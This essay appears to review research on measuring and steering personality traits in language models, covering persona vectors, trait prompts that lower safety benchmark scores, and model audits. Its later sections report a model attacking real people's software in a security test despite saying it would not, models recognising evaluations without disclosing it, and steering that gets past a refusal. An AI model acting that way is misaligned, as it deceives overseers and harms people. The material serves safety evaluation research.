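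Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In 1968 Walter Mischel challenged the idea of broad traits, arguing that behavior depends mainly on the situation and that trait scores predict it poorly. One reply was that traits predict the average of many acts much better than they predict a single act. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later offered another answer, describing personality as a system of thoughts and feelings that different situations activate. One person may be talkative with friends and quiet at work, while another is the reverse. They could be equally talkative on average, but each has a stable pattern that a friend could learn to predict. Wang and colleagues' proposal resembles this account.

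The comparison works well for rankings. Most people are louder at a party than in a library, but loudness can still be a trait as long as the loudest people in one place are usually the loudest in the other. When Didenko and colleagues tested the cultural values of 20 models, the models similarly kept much the same order across roles, topics and languages, even when their scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale.

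Didenko and colleagues also report a study by Trhlik and colleagues (2026), who ranked nine models on emotions and Big Five traits in the text they wrote for five kinds of use. Agreement between the five rankings, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. For five rankings without ties, W corresponds to an average rank correlation of

r = (5W − 1) / 4

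which gives about 0.58. Individual traits and emotions ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 on W, or from about 0.20 to 0.88 as correlations. Some differences between models therefore carry over well from one use to another, and others hardly do.

The comparison with people fails because a model's situation is hard to separate from its personality. A shy person is already shy before arriving at a party, but a single prompt can tell a model both "you are at a party" and "you are shy." It is unclear whether the second sentence describes the model's circumstances or replaces the character being tested. People also choose many of their own situations, which helps keep their behavior consistent, whereas users and developers choose a model's situations.

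Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can put the same model in exactly the same situation a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts. Psychologists could not do this with Mischel's subjects.

### Which individual the score describes

A personality score has to belong to someone or something, and philosophers disagree about what that is for a chatbot. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" that belongs to a thread of conversation, and not to the trained model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with other candidates:

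| Candidate | What counts as one individual | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Every conversation that uses the same weights | Behavior varies widely between conversations |
| Hardware | Everything that one machine runs | A conversation can move between machines, and one machine handles many conversations |
| Thread | A whole conversation, even if the company switches models partway | The new model has only the transcript to work from |
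| Virtual instance | The part of a conversation that one model runs | Its character can change partway |
| Persona in a conversation | The part in which one character is active | A new character begins with the old one's memories |
| Persona across conversations | Every occasion on which a model has that character | Characters may not have clear boundaries |

Beckmann and Butlin consider the last three the strongest. They favor the virtual instance over the thread because a model carries more than the transcript from one word to the next. In one experiment, Claude had to complete a rhyme and represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the line. A different model that took over halfway would have the words so far but not the plan, and might choose another ending.

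One objection to both persona views is that a persona is a personality, not an individual. The character of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, changed dramatically after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most people would say he was still the same person. Loi treats personality and individual identity as separate questions. The same recognizable character can appear in separate conversations or even in another company's model, and a conversation can continue after the character in it has changed. If the two questions are separate, researchers can study a model's character before philosophers agree on what entity has that character.

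Researchers still have to decide what counts as one respondent. Lin argues that a model is neither a single participant nor a population, so researchers cannot treat repeated answers from one model as a sample of people.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that even in humans, a statistical model of how people differ does not show what causes one person's answers. Similarly, finding a clear sociability factor across 200 language models would not show that sociability made one of them answer 4 to the item about parties.

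The choice of individual also determines which answers count as unreliable. If each conversation is a separate individual, a model that answers 4 today and 2 in a new chat tomorrow has not contradicted itself, because the answers come from two individuals. If the individual is the default assistant, the same pair of answers is evidence against a stable trait. A company choosing a chatbot has reason to treat the default assistant as the individual, because its customers will start new conversations every day and expect the same assistant each time.

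## Personality measurement in AI safety work

Trait measurement might help a company decide whether an assistant is safe before releasing it. A rising score for callousness or flattery could be an early warning of harm in situations nobody has tested. Comparing scores between versions could show that an update has changed a model's character even though its abilities look the same. Some products adapt their personality to each user, and evaluators would like to know whether a chatbot that becomes warmer also becomes less honest. All these uses depend on a link between the measured trait and risky behavior.

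### Trait prompts and safety benchmarks

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, looked for this link by changing models' traits. They gave five models system prompts made of the adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues had compiled, each preceded by "extremely", then ran standard benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, one part of ETHICS tests whether a model can judge if everyday actions are wrong, and MMLU tests general knowledge. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy changed from its score without a trait prompt.

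| Model | Low conscientiousness: TruthfulQA / ETHICS / MMLU | Low agreeableness: TruthfulQA / ETHICS / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −38.8 / −32.7 / −16.8 | −2.7 / −30.1 / −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | −28.2 / −21.8 / −8.0 | −14.3 / −28.6 / −4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1.0 / −11.7 / −4.6 | −1.9 / −20.0 / −10.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −12.2 / −4.8 / −2.7 | −2.7 / −20.2 / −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.2 / −4.5 / −1.1 | −3.1 / −32.0 / −1.8 |

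Fitz and colleagues write that low conscientiousness reduced the scores of the models they discuss by 20 to 40 points on safety tasks. Their table supports this for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, but the other three models lost at most about 12 points on TruthfulQA and ETHICS. Low agreeableness affected ETHICS scores more evenly across models.

The other traits mattered less. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 9 points in all five models. High neuroticism lowered ETHICS scores by more than 10 points in the two Llama 3 models and by less than 2 in the others. Low openness lowered Llama 3 70B's TruthfulQA score by 20.5 points and Llama 4 Maverick's by 10.1, but had little effect on the other models. Asking for high conscientiousness changed TruthfulQA scores by no more than 2.2 points in either direction.

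Fitz and colleagues also count lower scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, as a loss of safety, although a careless character does not become more dangerous by getting more questions about pathogens wrong.

The prompts explain much of the rest. The adjectives for low agreeableness include "immoral" and "dishonest", and those for low conscientiousness include "careless" and "unsure". A model that gives immoral or careless answers is following its instructions. With the low-conscientiousness prompt, GPT-4.1 changed its answer 98.8 percent of the time when the user challenged it, compared with 9.5 percent without the prompt, as an "unsure" character would. Its ETHICS score fell to 38.7 percent. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Unless many replies were unusable, the model must often have recognized the right answer and given the wrong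 one.

An experiment like this can't show that default scores predict risk. If a manager told every employee to be careless for a day, the quality of their work would fall, but that would not show that a questionnaire can identify careless employees. The manager would have to compare the questionnaire scores and work of employees who had received no such instruction. Among the five models without trait prompts, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest self-report score for conscientiousness (3.37) but the second-highest TruthfulQA score (78.1 percent). Llama 3 8B had a higher conscientiousness score (3.83) but scored only 49.6 percent on TruthfulQA. Five models are far too few to establish a pattern.

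The same end of a trait can also improve safety on one measure and worsen it on another. Low agreeableness worsened ETHICS scores but made all five models less likely to abandon an answer under pressure. In Llama 3 70B, the rate of abandoning answers fell from 79.2 to 6.4 percent.

The experiment is more useful as a warning about system prompts. When Fitz and colleagues combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, GPT-4.1's score fell 26.4 points on ETHICS but only 0.5 on MMLU. A company that lets customers set a chatbot's personality could therefore miss a serious change if it tested only the chatbot's capabilities.

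### How persona vectors work

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, look for traits in a model's activations instead of its answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents them as a way to monitor and control character without retraining. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use a procedure that begins with a description of the trait:

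1. Write two opposing instructions, such as one telling the model to flatter the user and one telling it to be candid, along with questions likely to bring out the difference.
2. Have the model answer the questions under each instruction, and collect one set of replies that show the trait and one set that do not.
3. Average the activations at one layer over each set and subtract the second average from the first.

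The result is the persona vector, *v*, which developers can use for steering, like the directions described earlier. To monitor the model during use, a developer calculates how far the activations *h* of a new reply extend in the direction of *v*:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations average (4, 3) for flattering replies and (1, −1) for candid ones, then the difference *v* is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A new reply with activations (2, 1) has a projection of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5, or 2. The average projection is 4.8 for flattering replies and −0.2 for candid ones, so the new reply is slightly closer to the candid average.

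Developers can also use projections to flag training data. They compare the replies in a dataset with the replies the model would have given to the same prompts. If the dataset's replies have higher projections for flattery, training on them will probably make the model more flattering, so developers can remove the worst examples first.

A related method monitors a model during fine-tuning to catch emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extracts seven trait directions before fine-tuning, each from 150 examples of the trait and 150 of its opposite, and measures the model's position along them at every saved checkpoint.

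*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) finds directions for the Big Five traits by regression on characters' trait scores, so the directions reflect the degree of a trait, not just its presence.

A direction may not measure exactly the trait it is named after. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares several ways of training a model to give advice. Fine-tuning on human replies moved the model 2.4 standard deviations along the "impolite" direction and 1.5 along the "evil" one, while two other training methods moved it by no more than about 0.3 on any trait. People who give advice are often blunter than chatbots, and the "evil" direction may partly respond to bluntness. The paper describes its directions as "operational readouts" rather than independent psychological assessments.

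### An audit of two open models

Zeng and colleagues used persona vectors to audit Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B for 53 traits, including the Big Five. GPT-OSS-20B also rated how strongly replies expressed each trait, from 0 to 100, with and without steering. A trait was "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. It was "steerable" if the unsteered score was below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. It was "intractable" if steering had little effect on a low score, or if the model did not produce the examples needed to find the trait's vector.

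| Type of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | GPT-OSS-20B: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's manner | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General, including the Big Five | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Work as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Both models mostly expressed traits a developer would want, such as empathy, patience and resourcefulness. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable. Six of these seven, and none of the ten undesirable traits, were natural in both models.

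The traits that the models suppressed were often easy to bring out. Steering raised exaggeration by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in GPT-OSS-20B, and sycophancy by 33 in GPT-OSS-20B. Neuroticism also rose sharply in Qwen3-8B, so a model that is calm by default may still act anxious when steered.

GPT-OSS-20B resisted "evil" most clearly, refusing to write any examples of it. Zeng and colleagues then extracted the direction for evil from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original model. The average evil score rose to 62, although scores for individual replies varied widely. In some replies, the model identified in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content and changed course. A model's refusal to express a trait is therefore poor evidence that it can't express it.

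The categories are rough because a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, so natural traits had little room to respond to steering. GPT-OSS-20B also rated its own replies. The researchers did not test random directions of the same length, which would have shown how much any disturbance changes the scores.

The result for agent traits is the least reassuring, even though "ethical" was natural in both models. The questions described a situation and typically asked how the model would proceed, so the replies were statements about what it would do, which can differ from what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated a security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm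 real people.

### What system cards measure

Anthropic's release documents rely mainly on behavioral evidence. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists its primary evidence on alignment as reports from pilot use, monitoring, tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), an automated behavioral audit and outside testing. None of these is a personality inventory. In the audit, AI systems put the model through many scenarios and score the transcripts for particular kinds of conduct.

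Anthropic also uses the audit to compare versions. The company reports that Claude Opus 5 scored better than any earlier model, and describes the later Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior. Some of the scores resemble traits. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, lists warmth and "character drift" among them. Sherwood News reports that the audit of Mythos 5 found character drift in a transcript of an AI-led therapy session.

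The welfare assessments use self-report. *Section 5*, from the same set of notes, describes three long interviews in which Mythos Preview could consult internal documents and a draft of the report about it. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, covering matters such as covert capabilities and unknown misalignment, and none concerns a personality score.

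### Rules on AI personality

According to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García and colleagues worry that shaping a chatbot's personality could make it more persuasive and help it manipulate users. They call for urgent regulation that makes more use of trait measurement, and suggest that their public data and code could help audit models before release. Serapio-García argues that rules are pointless if regulators do not know what they are measuring, and warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable but act aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts.

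The argument for validation is sound, because a legal limit based on an invalid test would reward developers for improving a model's questionnaire answers. But the team validated its method on assigned characters, so the method is better suited to checking how far a user or company can reshape a model than to certifying the model's default character. A regulator could also limit a specific behavior, such as how often a chatbot endorses a false belief after adapting to a user. That would still require a validated test, but not an agreed definition of agreeableness.

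### Recognized tests and misleading labels

A reassuring score is weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested. Personality inventories are especially easy to recognize, and some models have memorized parts of them, but behavioral tests have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity suggests it can largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that AI systems are losing some of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior.

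A model may recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of recognition inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such signs were connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

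cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. If recognition makes a model more careful, the audit will underestimate the risk. If the model instead behaves recklessly because it thinks nothing is real, the audit could overestimate it.

Trait labels can also hide which behavior an evaluator observed. For example, the "responsible" factor derived from agents' work records turned out to count polite words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 avoids this problem by reporting specific behaviors. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Either change could lower an agreeableness score, though only the first is an improvement.
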